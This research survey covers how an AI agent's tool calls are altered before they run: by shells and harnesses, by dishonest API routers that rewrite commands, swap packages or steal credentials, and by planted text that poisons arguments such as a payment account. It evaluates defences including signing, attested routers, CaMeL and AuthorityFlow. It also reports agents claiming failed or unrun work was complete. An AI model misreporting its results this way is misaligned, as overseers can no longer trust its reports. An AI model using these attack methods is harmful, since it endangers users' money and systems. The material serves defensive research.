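Tools that take named values and don't use a shell are safer, but they can still change an input. Yang and colleagues tested 22 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and ten changed an input. One that fetches web pages turned a backslash in an address into a forward slash. Another, asked to write a file named `a:b` on Windows, stored the text in a hidden part of a file named `a`. In the main group of servers, every call with a changed input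 returned success to the agent, and no tool description mentioned the change.

### The same answer with one more parser

In *QuoteBench*, an independent experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a single hop. They gave language models 56 small Bash tasks, such as writing an exact text to a file, and ran each answer once directly and once through an additional shell that read the text inside double quotation marks. Commands sent to a remote computer often pass through such a second shell. The researchers then checked the files and other results byte by byte. Because the answer was identical in both runs, the extra shell must have caused any difference in the results.

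Success fell by 55 to 73 percentage points for all eight model configurations. GPT-5.6-sol, for instance, fell from 94.6% to 30.4%. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a real remote-login program, and the losses were almost identical. When they correctly escaped the text before the extra shell read it, every answer that had worked when run directly worked again.

Two easy ways of detecting the damage did poorly. An exit code of zero normally indicates success, but between 23% and 47% of the failing runs returned zero. ShellCheck, which looks for mistakes in shell scripts, flagged only 34.6% of the answers that the extra shell broke. It examines the command as written, and most of these commands were fine until the extra shell interpreted them.

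Li and colleagues deliberately chose inputs that cause quoting problems, and they warn that their results do not show how often these problems occur in practice. The recorded sessions are better evidence of that frequency.

### Why the model gets the blame

When software changes a command and the command fails, the error message usually refers to the agent's text. In one test, Yang and colleagues asked 15 models to repair a program and run its test file, named `test_app (v2) & more.py`. The 13 models used through an online service put the name in quotation marks, as PowerShell requires. The harness removed the marks at launch, and PowerShell returned an error about a forbidden ampersand. The models then began revising a command that had been correct.

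People reading the same record can make this mistake too. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 255 reports of bugs that appear only when a harness mishandles a particular response from the model. In 108 of these, the agent seemed to run normally but produced a wrong result without warning. Users often asked for safeguards in the harness, while developers sometimes blamed the model.

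Yang and colleagues tested whether automatic methods can tell the two causes apart. Two people independently labelled a sample of failures with error messages, without seeing the detector's verdict. They agreed on 102 failures and attributed 56 of those to the path. The comparison included three judges from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), in which a language model reads the log of a failed run. One judge receives the whole log. Another receives one more step at a time and stops when it flags an error. The third repeatedly halves the log to narrow down the faulty step.

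| Method | Path-caused failures identified (of 56) | Other failures wrongly blamed on the path (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Witness and receiver's parser | 54 | 1 |
| Language model, whole log at once | 0 | 0 |
| Language model, step by step | 29 | 20 |
| Language model, halving the log | 25 | 20 |
| Character-by-character comparison | 13 | 5 |

The judge that read the whole log blamed the model for 97 of the 102 failures. The other two judges found about half of the path-caused failures, but also blamed the path for 20 of the 46 it had not caused, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two kinds of failure. A stronger model might do better than Qwen2.5-72B, which Yang and colleagues used for all three judges. The judges also originally had a different task, naming the agent and step at fault, and Yang and colleagues counted a verdict against a tool as one against the path. Even so, the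 log lacks the decisive evidence, because it records what the agent sent and what came back, but not what the shell or the program received.

Even with both the sent and received texts, character-by-character comparison makes mistakes. In a second labelled sample of 115 such pairs, it wrongly flagged 15 of the 35 whose meaning had not changed. The receiver's parser classified all 115 correctly. The 15 of 35 is not a false alarm rate for everyday use, because Yang and colleagues sampled separately from each of their detector's verdicts, and live traffic would contain a much higher proportion of ordinary commands.

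All 102 failures produced error messages, so the table doesn't directly measure silent changes. The evidence on those comes from the 115 pairs, the introduced faults, and a further test in which Yang and colleagues altered 297 command texts. Bash executed 262 of the altered texts differently from the originals, and the parser comparison caught all of those.

### Failed runs that agents reported as complete

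Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, IEC-Bench, to measure how changed calls affect an agent's work. They based it on changes they had seen in real use. Its core is 67 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair need the same tool calls and differ only in one piece of text and the data built from it. The text in the hazardous task triggers a change on the path, and the text in the harmless task does not. If an agent passes the harmless task but fails the hazardous one, the path is the likely cause. The benchmark also contains multi-line programs, tasks from an existing benchmark of terminal work, and 135 chains of three to seven calls in which later calls use earlier results. Yang and colleagues tested four models with six ways of delivering calls.

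Across the hazardous tasks and multi-line programs, 949 runs failed, and the agent reported 665 of them (70.1%) as completed. Not all of these failures came from a changed call, and the four models are well behind the leading ones of 2026. But a separate test with 13 models had similar results. Each model had to commit a change three times with a message containing quotation marks, and each wrote a correct git command. Only one of the 39 commits had the intended message, and 19 runs ended with the agent claiming success.

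An agent that relies on git's success message has no evidence of a problem, so it unknowingly repeats the error in its report. Some agents also reported work they had not done. For example, after its command failed, one model reported completion without having run its program. A monitor that reads only the agent's closing report would miss most of these failures.

Changed calls also distort comparisons between models. Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more chains than Hermes-3 when the tools received their arguments directly, but two fewer when the arguments passed through one method of launching PowerShell. After Yang and colleagues repaired that method, Qwen2.5-72B solved five more. Someone choosing a model from the unrepaired scores would have picked the weaker one because of how the harness started PowerShell.

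### Repairing the hop

Yang and colleagues' repair, INTACT, intercepts each command before it reaches the host wrapper and sends it by a route that the faulty hop does not interpret. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it writes the command to a file and passes on only a short instruction to run that file. The wrapper never handles the original command's text, so it can no longer cut the command or merge its backslashes.

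Some hops have no such route. Windows PowerShell 5.1 always builds a single string for the outside program, so INTACT rewrites each fixed argument to suit that program's rules for splitting the string. The commit message becomes `Fix \"save\" button`. Git treats a quotation mark after a backslash as part of the text, so it stores the message with its quotation marks. The repair has to match the hop, and when Yang and colleagues instead put new quotation marks around every argument, they undid only 3 of the 30 introduced faults.

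If no method can deliver a command unchanged, INTACT refuses to run it and reports to the agent what it did not execute and why, so the agent sees a failure instead of unknowingly running an altered command. INTACT always refuses multi-line commands for cmd.exe for this reason.

The 79.2% recovery rate in the study's abstract comes from the benchmark, not from the commercial deployment mentioned alongside it. Yang and colleagues took 173 hazardous tasks that had failed with a changed call and replayed the agent's recorded actions over the repaired path, and 137 of them succeeded. Of the 36 that still failed, 22 went wrong at an action that no hop had changed, and in 12 the agent had already given up after a misleading error. As a control, they replayed 187 failures that had no changed call, and none succeeded after the repair.

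The gains were larger when agents could react to the repaired path. On the PowerShell launch with two faulty hops, three models together passed 26 of 201 task attempts without INTACT and 127 with it. Without INTACT, they still passed only 50 when they could reflect and retry up to ten times, using the benchmark's own checker to see whether they had succeeded.

Better information did not help these models much. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader "intent-execution gap", which also covers harnesses that give the model poor information about what happened. The paper's harness returns the command, its status, exit code, output and any error text after every shell call. When Yang and colleagues added this feedback to the PowerShell launch, the models passed 23 of the 201 attempts, slightly fewer than without it. Even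 showing two of the models the sent and received versions of each call, with the faulty hop named, made no significant difference on the chains.

They conclude that an agent cannot itself compensate for software that changes its command before it runs, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the model. When they told GPT-5.6-sol in one sentence that an extra shell would read its answer, its success through that shell rose from 30.4% to 91.1%. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, did not improve at all. But GPT-5.6-sol's rewritten answers succeeded only 55.4% of the time when run directly. An agent would therefore need to know exactly which programs will read its command, and a harness is much better placed to know that.

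A newer version of PowerShell is another remedy for the commit message problem. Since version 7.3, PowerShell has preserved quotation marks inside arguments and kept empty arguments. On Windows, however, it still passes arguments the old way to batch files and cmd.exe, and the harnesses in the study used version 5.1.

During the last three weeks of the recorded sessions, INTACT rerouted 3,577 Bash calls, including all 227 that would otherwise have changed, and added a median of four milliseconds to each. It needed only the emitted call and the rules of each receiving program, not a judgement about what the user wanted. Because it doesn't judge intent, if an intermediary deliberately rewrites a call before it reaches the harness, INTACT will deliver the rewritten version. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) shows that attackers can also exploit cases in which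 the program that checks a call and the program that runs it read the same text differently.

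## Can a client tell that an intermediary has rewritten a call?

The shells and harnesses that damage commands by accident follow known rules, so a monitor can replay each hop to check what that hop does to the command. But a dishonest router runs on someone else's computer, and the client (the agent and its harness) receives only what the router delivers.

The router can read the traffic without breaking any encryption because the user enters the router's address in the agent's settings, where the provider's address would normally go. The agent opens an encrypted connection to the router, which decrypts the request, picks a provider and opens a second encrypted connection to it. Everything is in plain text between the two connections. Stricter connection settings don't change this. Certificate pinning, which makes the agent accept only one particular server, confirms that the agent has reached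 the router the user chose, but not that the router passed on the provider's answer unchanged.

People use routers to save money, reach many models with one key, or get access where a provider doesn't sell its service. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large routing service. A custom connection made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those let users supply their own key or address. Most agents can therefore work through a router, though the survey doesn't show how many do.

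If a router changes the account number in the `make_payment` call from 4417 to 9082, the altered call still looks genuine. The tool exists, the arguments have the right names and types, and the new account number is valid. The provider didn't sign the original call, so the client has no signature to check. Asking the model again doesn't give the client a reliable copy to compare against, because the second answer comes through the same router.

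Liu and colleagues tested this with their own research router and four agent programs: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an account of their study, every rewritten command reached the agent in a valid form, as did 99.6% of install commands with a swapped software package. None of the four programs checked whether the call matched the provider's response. These figures count calls that reached the agent, and a permission prompt could still have stopped some of them from running.

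### Tests of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account with each router and connected it to a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious commands can do no lasting harm. The agent worked on tasks involving shell commands, package installations and file changes. The sandbox ran every call the routers returned and recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second agent reviewed the suspicious runs and sorted them into harmless rewriting, possible attacks and confirmed attacks.

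A router counted as injecting code only if it changed a call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. One paid router and eight free ones met this definition, about 2% of the total. One paid case is too few to tell whether paid routers are safer. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language markets and excluded routers that companies run for their own staff, so the 2% is not an estimate for routers in general.

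Copying a password or key leaves the traffic unchanged, so a client cannot detect it by examining calls. Liu and colleagues therefore planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in the traffic. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use them, so any use showed that someone had copied them on the way. Someone used the credentials sent through 17 of the free routers. Liu and colleagues also planted the key to a wallet holding a small amount of cryptocurrency, and one router emptied it.

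An honest router can still pass traffic to a dishonest one. A reseller may buy access from a second reseller, who uses a third service to reach the provider, and the client can see only the first. Liu and colleagues showed how easily this happens by setting up poorly protected routers as decoys. Outsiders found the decoys and added them to working routes, and 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex passed through them. In 401 of these sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so the user would not have been prompted to approve a rewritten command.

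### What short tests miss

Two of the nine injecting routers changed calls only under certain conditions. One left calls unchanged for the first 50 requests, so a test of 50 or fewer would have missed it. The other changed calls only when the agent ran commands without approval and the project used Rust or Go. A tester who approved each command would never have seen that attack, however long the test lasted. Other routers may have had conditions that the tests didn't meet, so there may have been more than nine that injected.

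In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) confirmed no injections in 3,332 responses. They tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and used the official services as controls. They screened answers to coding and setup requests for potentially harmful packages, commands and network destinations. They reviewed each match in context before counting it as an injection, since a legitimate setup guide may also tell the user to download and run a script.

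The two studies are compatible. If 2.1% of routers inject code, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, a random group of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sampled a different market, choosing services with English-language sites and card or PayPal payment. They sent separate requests and didn't run the returned calls, so they would have missed a router that injects code only during long sessions or for agents without approval prompts.

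If every response had the same independent chance of an injection, 3,332 clean responses would put that chance below about 1 in 1,100 with 95% confidence. But the conditional routers violate this assumption, because their chance is zero until a session meets their conditions.

Wu and colleagues also found a check that doesn't require judging whether a call looks malicious. They sent requests that explicitly disabled tools, and four routers returned tool calls anyway. The client knows which tools it allowed, so it can reject such a call with certainty. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, none of the routers returned tool calls, and the original cause may have been a fault rather than an attack. The check wouldn't catch a changed account number in a payment call that the client had allowed.

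### Three defences on the client's side

Liu and colleagues measured three defences that a client can install without the provider's help. The first is a policy gate that blocks by default. It lets shell commands download only from approved domains and install only approved packages. The second, anomaly screening, scores each call on features such as risky shell patterns and unusually random text. The third is an append-only log, where the client can add records but nobody can change old ones.

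| Defence | Rewritten commands caught | Swapped packages caught | Conditional attacks caught | False alarm rate | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% | Prevents |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% | Detects; prevents only if the harness holds flagged calls |
| Append-only log | None | None | None | None | Helps an investigation afterwards |

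The gate's perfect score comes from 1,000 attack samples that Liu and colleagues generated themselves. Each sample fetched something from an unapproved domain or installed an unapproved package, which is what the gate checks for. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew about the gate and used only approved domains or existing local files, the gate caught none of the attacks. All its false alarms were downloads from legitimate mirror sites missing from the approved list, and a user can fix this by adding those sites.

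Anomaly screening has a harder trade-off between missed changes and false alarms. With the false alarm rate limited to 1%, it caught only 43.5% of the rewritten commands and almost none of the swapped packages. At the more generous setting in the table, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags, as with the banks' name checks. If a router rewrote one command in 10,000, only about one flag in 750 would be correct.

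The log records each request, the response as it arrived, the router's address and a digest of the response. The recorded response already contains any change the router made, so the log alone can't show that a call was different when it left the provider. If someone later discovers that the router is dishonest, they can use the log to identify which sessions and credentials passed through it.

The gate and the screen probably wouldn't stop the diverted payment, because the account number isn't a domain or a package, and 9082 looks no more suspicious than 4417.

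### Lower catch rates on edits and plausible code

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, including faulty code and theft of private data as well as hostile commands. They recorded agents solving three real programming tasks, then replayed each recording with one malicious call inserted at a random point, so any difference from the original came from the inserted call. They did 1,200 runs per setting.

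Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the inserted calls in any of the modes tested, including modes with automatic review. In the automatic review modes, the agent sends a call to a model for a safety check, but the request and the response also pass through the router. Claude Code's planning mode, which is supposed to only read files, failed because the restriction is an instruction to the model, and the router adds its call after the model has responded.

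Fu and colleagues then tried an allowlist of domains and packages, and four reviewing models that Claude Code reached without going through the router. The table compares the simplest attack, in which the router replaces the whole response, with the subtlest, in which it generates a new response that blends the malicious call into the genuine answer.

| Check | Malicious calls blocked, response replaced | Malicious calls blocked, response blended | Harmless share of blocked calls |
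|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 30.8% | 35.5% to 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 39.8% | 21.1% to 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 39.1% | 9.0% to 14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 44.4% | 41.0% to 51.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 50.8% | 14.9% to 19.6% |

Across all four levels of subtlety, the allowlist blocked between 30.8% and 44.1% of malicious calls, and the reviewers blocked between 39.1% and 64.4%. The best reviewer depended on the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Pro narrowly led when the router replaced the response, but fell well behind Qwen3.6-Plus on blended responses. A stronger model might do better, but only on calls that are sent for review. In these tests, edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 samples, never triggered a review.

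The last column shows the share of blocked calls that were harmless. This differs from a false alarm rate, which is the share of all harmless calls that get blocked. The column's figures would be much higher in ordinary work, because every test run contained a malicious call.

The allowlist's results differ greatly from the 100% that Liu and colleagues measured for a similar gate, probably because of the choice of samples. Of Fu and colleagues' 400 malicious calls, 123 created or edited a file, and many such changes involve no domain or package for an allowlist to check.

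Luo and colleagues made detection even harder by changing code so that it still worked but became insecure. In one case, a router altered one line in Django, a widely used web framework, so that Django no longer neutralised untrusted text before displaying it. The project's tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

Several detectors received the altered code itself, with false alarms limited to 5%. The best one, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, caught 30% of 353 changes to short programming exercises and 9% of 58 changes to Django. It caught about five of the Django changes, and flagging at random would have caught about three. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injections caught 2% of the exercise changes and 9% of the Django changes, and a set of fixed policy rules caught none.

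From this, Luo and colleagues conclude that no test after the fact can tell altered responses from genuine ones. But in one of their own results, a statistical test that compared batches of responses with the genuine model's output flagged 54.2% of the altered runs at a 5% false alarm rate, even though the router had used the same model to smooth over its changes. Such a test can expose a dishonest router, but the harness can't use it to decide which call to stop because it judges a whole batch.

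The smoothing also requires an extra model call, which roughly doubles the tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) on each altered turn. Luo and colleagues suggest watching for this increase. But the client may see only the count that the router reports, and a high count may have an innocent explanation. Five of the routers Wu and colleagues studied reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, without any confirmed injection.

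### Responses signed by the provider

The client needs a reference copy from before the router touched the call, and the provider can supply one by signing its response. Mail services already sign emails in a similar way, under a scheme called DKIM, so that the recipient can detect changes made along the route. Luo and colleagues' version for agents, sign-c, adds a signing program next to the model and a checking program next to the agent. For each response, the signing program signs

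b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩,

where s is the session, t the turn, q the request and c the part of the response that determines what the agent does. The function κ puts the data into canonical form and H computes a digest. For the response, the canonical form contains the tool calls in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped.

The checking program recalculates b from what arrived and compares it with the signed version before the harness acts. If the router has changed 4417 to 9082, the digests differ and the program rejects the call. The session and turn numbers stop the router from reusing an old signed payment. The canonical form lets the router reorder fields or change spacing, as honest routers routinely do, without changing the digest.

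A router could remove the signature, so the checking program must be set up in advance to expect signed responses from this provider. It gets this setting and the provider's public key directly from the provider or as part of its own installation. The program then treats a missing signature as a failure, and the router can interfere only by withholding the response, which the user will notice. This protection fails if the router's operator also supplied the checking program.

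In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered call and none of 694 genuine responses from a general agent benchmark. It added a median of 3 milliseconds to model responses that took about 18 seconds. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not routers that translate one provider's format into another's, so the false alarm rate for those is unknown. The signature doesn't cover ordinary prose, so a router can still change the model's explanation to the user. Apparently only the design's optional encryption protects the wording of the prompt.

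A valid signature proves that the call matches the one the provider signed. It doesn't stop a router from copying credentials, because they pass through the router in the request. Signing takes little computation, but the provider has to introduce it. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed tool calls in April 2026, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, revised that October, still describes signing as something providers have yet to offer.

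### Routers sealed in attested hardware

A router's operator can also give up the ability to read and change the traffic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes AEGIS, a design that runs the router's message-handling code inside an enclave, a region of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. The hardware computes and signs a digest of the enclave's program, a process called attestation. The client compares this digest with the one it expects and sends its request only if they match. The client's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, so the operator's software outside the enclave carries only encrypted text.

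The client still can't compare the response with the provider's original. It relies on knowing which program relayed the response, and that program passes messages on unchanged and sends them only to a fixed list of providers. The operator therefore also can't copy credentials from the messages or add another router.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the expected digest. AEGIS keeps the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. In a small trial with ten planted faults, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

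AEGIS blocked all the attack types that Liu and colleagues had described, including credential theft, and added about six milliseconds per request. The provider doesn't have to change anything, but the router's operator has to adopt the design and clients have to trust the maker of the hardware. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, and the design doesn't protect against attacks that extract data from the processor itself. Other attested routers exist, but according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, they verify the enclave only after the client has sent its data, and they attest larger programs or ones that transform the messages.

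### When the model emits the wrong account

Neither signed responses nor attested routers check whether the model's output is correct. If the planted email caused the model itself to emit 9082, the provider signs that call, the attested router delivers it unchanged, and every check passes.

A signed call is still useful as a reference copy, because a shell or payment program may accidentally change the call later in the path. But a signature doesn't show which account belongs to the supplier, so a monitor needs that information from another source to detect that the signed call itself names the wrong account.

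## How can a monitor recognise a wrong value in the right action?

Suppose the user tells the agent to pay invoice INV 2041 to the account in the company's supplier register, and the planted note in the email thread again leads the agent to use 9082 instead of 4417. The agent still makes the payment the user asked for, with the right reference and amount.

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes parameter poisoning, in which an attacker leaves the intended action in place but changes one or more of its arguments, such as the recipient, the amount or a location. Agents constantly fill in arguments from documents they have just read, so a new value in a call is not suspicious in itself.

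### Why checks on actions miss the change

Many defences look for an action that the user's task doesn't explain. For example, *APEX* (2026) explains that MELON runs the agent a second time on the same retrieved text but without the user's task. If a tool call appears in both runs, the retrieved text must have caused it, and MELON flags the call. This works for an email that orders the agent to forward all files, because the agent tries to forward them in both runs. The note about the supplier's account doesn't order anything, so without a payment task the agent has no reason to pay anyone. The payment appears only in the original run, and MELON lets it through.

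DRIFT plans the sequence of tools in advance and keeps a checklist of expected arguments. But the checklist can't contain a value the agent hasn't looked up yet. According to *MetaPI* (2026), a study of how to build prompt injection tests, this kind of checklist skips an argument if the expected value is empty or a placeholder such as `{recipient}`. The checklist may record that the recipient should come from a certain file, but nothing verifies that it did.

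Some attacks don't affect any tool call. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the user wants a summary of an invoice for $500, and a planted instruction makes the agent report $50. A monitor that watches only tool calls would not see the wrong amount.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Instruction Override* that looking for suspicious wording also has limits. They built 90 cases in which a vendor, a code contributor or a party to a dispute tries to change a decision within the user's own task. In one case, an online marketplace's order record authorises a refund of $899.99 for a damaged item, and the buyer submits evidence intended to raise it to $1,074.99. In some versions, the buyer simply demands the higher sum. In others, the buyer claims that policy adds repair costs, that a lower refund will trigger a chargeback, or that $1,074.99 is the authorised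 total.

Across five models, 17.0% of these attacks succeeded without a defence, and 15.4% succeeded when a policy restricted the agent's tool calls. A defence that detects and removes planted text cut the success rate of plain demands to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time. A false claim such as "The authorised total is $1,074.99" reads like any other fact in a dispute file.

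Zhang and colleagues therefore define an injection as outside text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The buyer can say what happened to the item, but the order record determines the refund.

### Recording where each value came from

To apply that definition, a monitor needs a record of where each value came from. It can label each value when it enters the system, so 4417 gets the label "supplier register" and 9082 gets "email". The label stays with the value when a program copies or stores it. Before the payment runs, the monitor checks the account number's label against a rule, such as "account numbers must come from the supplier register". This check doesn't depend on whether 9082 looks suspicious. Computer scientists call this information-flow tracking and have studied it since the 1970s. It is the natural way to enforce what Qu and colleagues call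 Data Flow Integrity.

Programs also combine values, so the monitor needs a rule for the label of the result. PACT, a monitor that Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, propose, records a set of sources O and a trust level τ for each value. Leaving out a part that tracks outstanding checks, its rule is

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)⟩.

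When an agent combines two values, the result keeps all their sources and takes the lower of the two trust levels. If the agent adds a delivery charge from an email to a price from a signed contract, the total has both sources but only the email's trust level.

A monitor should apply a separate rule to each argument of a call, because a source that is acceptable for one argument may not be acceptable for another. Fan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of a web page emailed to a boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. A monitor that makes one decision for the whole call either blocks the task or lets the page determine the recipient too.

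Santos-Grueiro tracks everything that influenced a value, including whatever led the agent to select it, and rejects the call if this record is incomplete. Recording only where the value's characters came from is not enough. Suppose the planted note says that the invoice belongs to another supplier in the register, one that the attacker controls. The agent then copies the account number from the register, so a simple label would be "supplier register", even though the email determined which entry the agent used.

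Labels are easy to maintain in an ordinary program but not inside a language model. The model reads the register entry and the email as one stream of text and writes a new account number without a label. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that a value loses its provenance markers as soon as it enters the model's conversation. A monitor must then either keep outside values away from the model that plans the actions, as CaMeL does, or reconstruct their provenance afterwards, as AuthorityFlow does.

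### CaMeL fixes the program in advance

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection for two and a half years.

CaMeL uses two language models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the documents, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might be:

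```
invoice = find_invoice("INV 2041")
amount  = extract("amount due", invoice)
account = look_up_in_register("supplier of INV 2041")
make_payment(account, "INV 2041", amount)
```

The quarantined model carries out the `extract` step. It reads the invoice but can't use tools or send instructions back to the planning model. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or blocks the call according to those tags.

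The planted note can't add a step to this program or change where the account number comes from. If the planning model had written a program that extracts the account number from the email, the number would carry the email's tag, and a policy that allows only account numbers from the register would block the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an address that the quarantined model extracts from an email is still marked as untrusted when it reaches the recipient field.

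With CaMeL, someone still has to write the company's policy for each tool and decide which sources count as trusted. If the policy for `make_payment` covers the account but not the amount, text planted in the invoice can lead the quarantined model to extract the wrong amount.

Planning before reading also makes the agent less capable. If the register has two entries for the supplier, the planning model can't look at the invoice to choose between them. PACT instead checks the arguments of each call and lets the agent change its plan as it reads. On AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for prompt injection, PACT stopped every attack with the three strongest models tested and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks. That was 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security.

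### AuthorityFlow checks the evidence for each argument

AuthorityFlow, which Wang and colleagues developed, also lets the agent plan freely. It inspects each call just before execution, in four steps.

It first divides what the agent has read into pieces that each have a single origin. One tool result may need several pieces. For example, a bank transaction contains both an amount recorded by the bank and a note written by the sender. It then gives each piece r a basic label of high, low or unknown authority. A sender can't raise a note's label by calling it an official correction.

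Next, AuthorityFlow uses the request and the tool descriptions to determine which pieces may support which facts in this task. It sets A(r, f) = 1 if piece r may support fact f, and 0 otherwise. In the invoice example, the supplier register may be used to establish the supplier's account, and the invoice to establish the amount due. The email may be used for neither. AuthorityFlow freezes these permissions before it examines the agent's arguments, so the agent can't change them afterwards to justify an argument.

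The third step traces each argument to the facts it depends on, and each fact to its evidence. The account number depends on which supplier issued the invoice and which account that supplier has. This step catches the note that points to another supplier in the register, because the email is not valid evidence of who issued the invoice, even though the register is valid evidence of that supplier's account.

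Finally, AuthorityFlow checks each fact f against its evidence E:

V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ Auth(E, f).

S is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, regardless of who wrote it. Auth is 1 if every piece of the evidence has permission to decide that fact. The symbol ∧ means that both must be 1. An argument passes only if all its facts pass, and the call runs only if all its important arguments pass. For the supplier's account, the formula gives:

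| Account in the call | Evidence | S | Auth | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9082 | The note in the email | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9082 | The register entry, which lists 4417 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4417 | The register entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row shows why a source's authority alone isn't enough. A model might justify accepting 9082 by citing the register because it is trusted, even though the register doesn't contain that number.

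When an argument fails the check, AuthorityFlow blocks the call. An optional repair step, which Wang and colleagues call purification, can propose another value, but that value must pass the same check.

### Results on FactAuthBench

Wang and colleagues tested these defences on FactAuthBench, a benchmark they built from AgentDojo's banking, travel, office and Slack messaging tasks. It contains 144 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same user task, but only one contains the attacker's text. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a call that runs. The results below are for agents using the model Qwen3.6-27B.

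| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 90.28% | 3.47% |
| MELON | 79.17% | 86.81% | 2.78% |
| DRIFT | 39.58% | 86.11% | 44.44% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 82.64% | 27.08% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 9.03% | 84.72% | 58.33% |
| CaMeL | 0.69% | 43.75% | 29.17% |

CaMeL let one attack through, and AuthorityFlow let through 13. But AuthorityFlow completed 119 of the 144 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 63 for CaMeL. A company that can make a blocked payment by hand might still prefer CaMeL for large transfers, but an agent that stops on more than half of its ordinary tasks saves little work.

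CaMeL's low attack rate may be partly due to tasks that failed early, since an agent that never reaches the payment step can't pay the attacker. *MetaPI* reports a similar effect for a defence that plans before it acts, where many runs never reached the planted text.

The last column shows that simply blocking calls can leave tasks unfinished. AuthorityFlow stopped far more attacks than DRIFT but completed fewer of the attacked tasks until Wang and colleagues added the repair step. With GPT-4o as the agent, AuthorityFlow reduced attack success from 57.64% to 5.56%, and CaMeL reduced it to 2.08%.

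Wang and colleagues built both the benchmark and AuthorityFlow, so the cases may suit their method. The 93.06% figure also doesn't estimate how often such attacks work in practice. Their attacker may know the user's task and can write the planted text to fit it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, where only 17.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence, the attacker didn't know the exact task, and the user specified which source was authoritative. The two studies also used different models, so the gap between their results has several possible explanations.

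AuthorityFlow's formula is exact, but some of its inputs come from a language model that judges whether the evidence supports a fact. The method's performance depends heavily on which model does this checking. When GPT-4o replaced Qwen3.6-27B, 15.28% of attacks succeeded, and with Llama-3.3-70B, 24.31% did. Llama also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack to 62.50%. The checking model has to read text that the attacker wrote, and Wang and colleagues list its robustness against adversarial reasoning as a problem for future work.

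Removing only the check on the source's authority raised attack success to 62.50%, while removing only the check that the evidence supports the value raised it to 28.47%. The authority check therefore provides most of the protection, but a trusted source is little use if nobody checks what it contains.

### Comparing the proposed action with others

VIGIL and PROVISO examine more than one possible action before the agent commits to one. VIGIL (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a defence against malicious tools. In one test, the description of a money transfer tool contains an invented regulation that requires the agent to replace the recipient the user named. This is parameter poisoning through the tool's description, which agents usually treat as authoritative.

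VIGIL derives constraints from the user's request alone, before it processes anything from the tools. It rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, so that text such as "you must use this account" no longer reads as a command. The agent then plans several courses of action without executing them. A language model checks whether each one respects the constraints and is a necessary step towards the user's goal. If one fails this check, the agent goes back and tries another.

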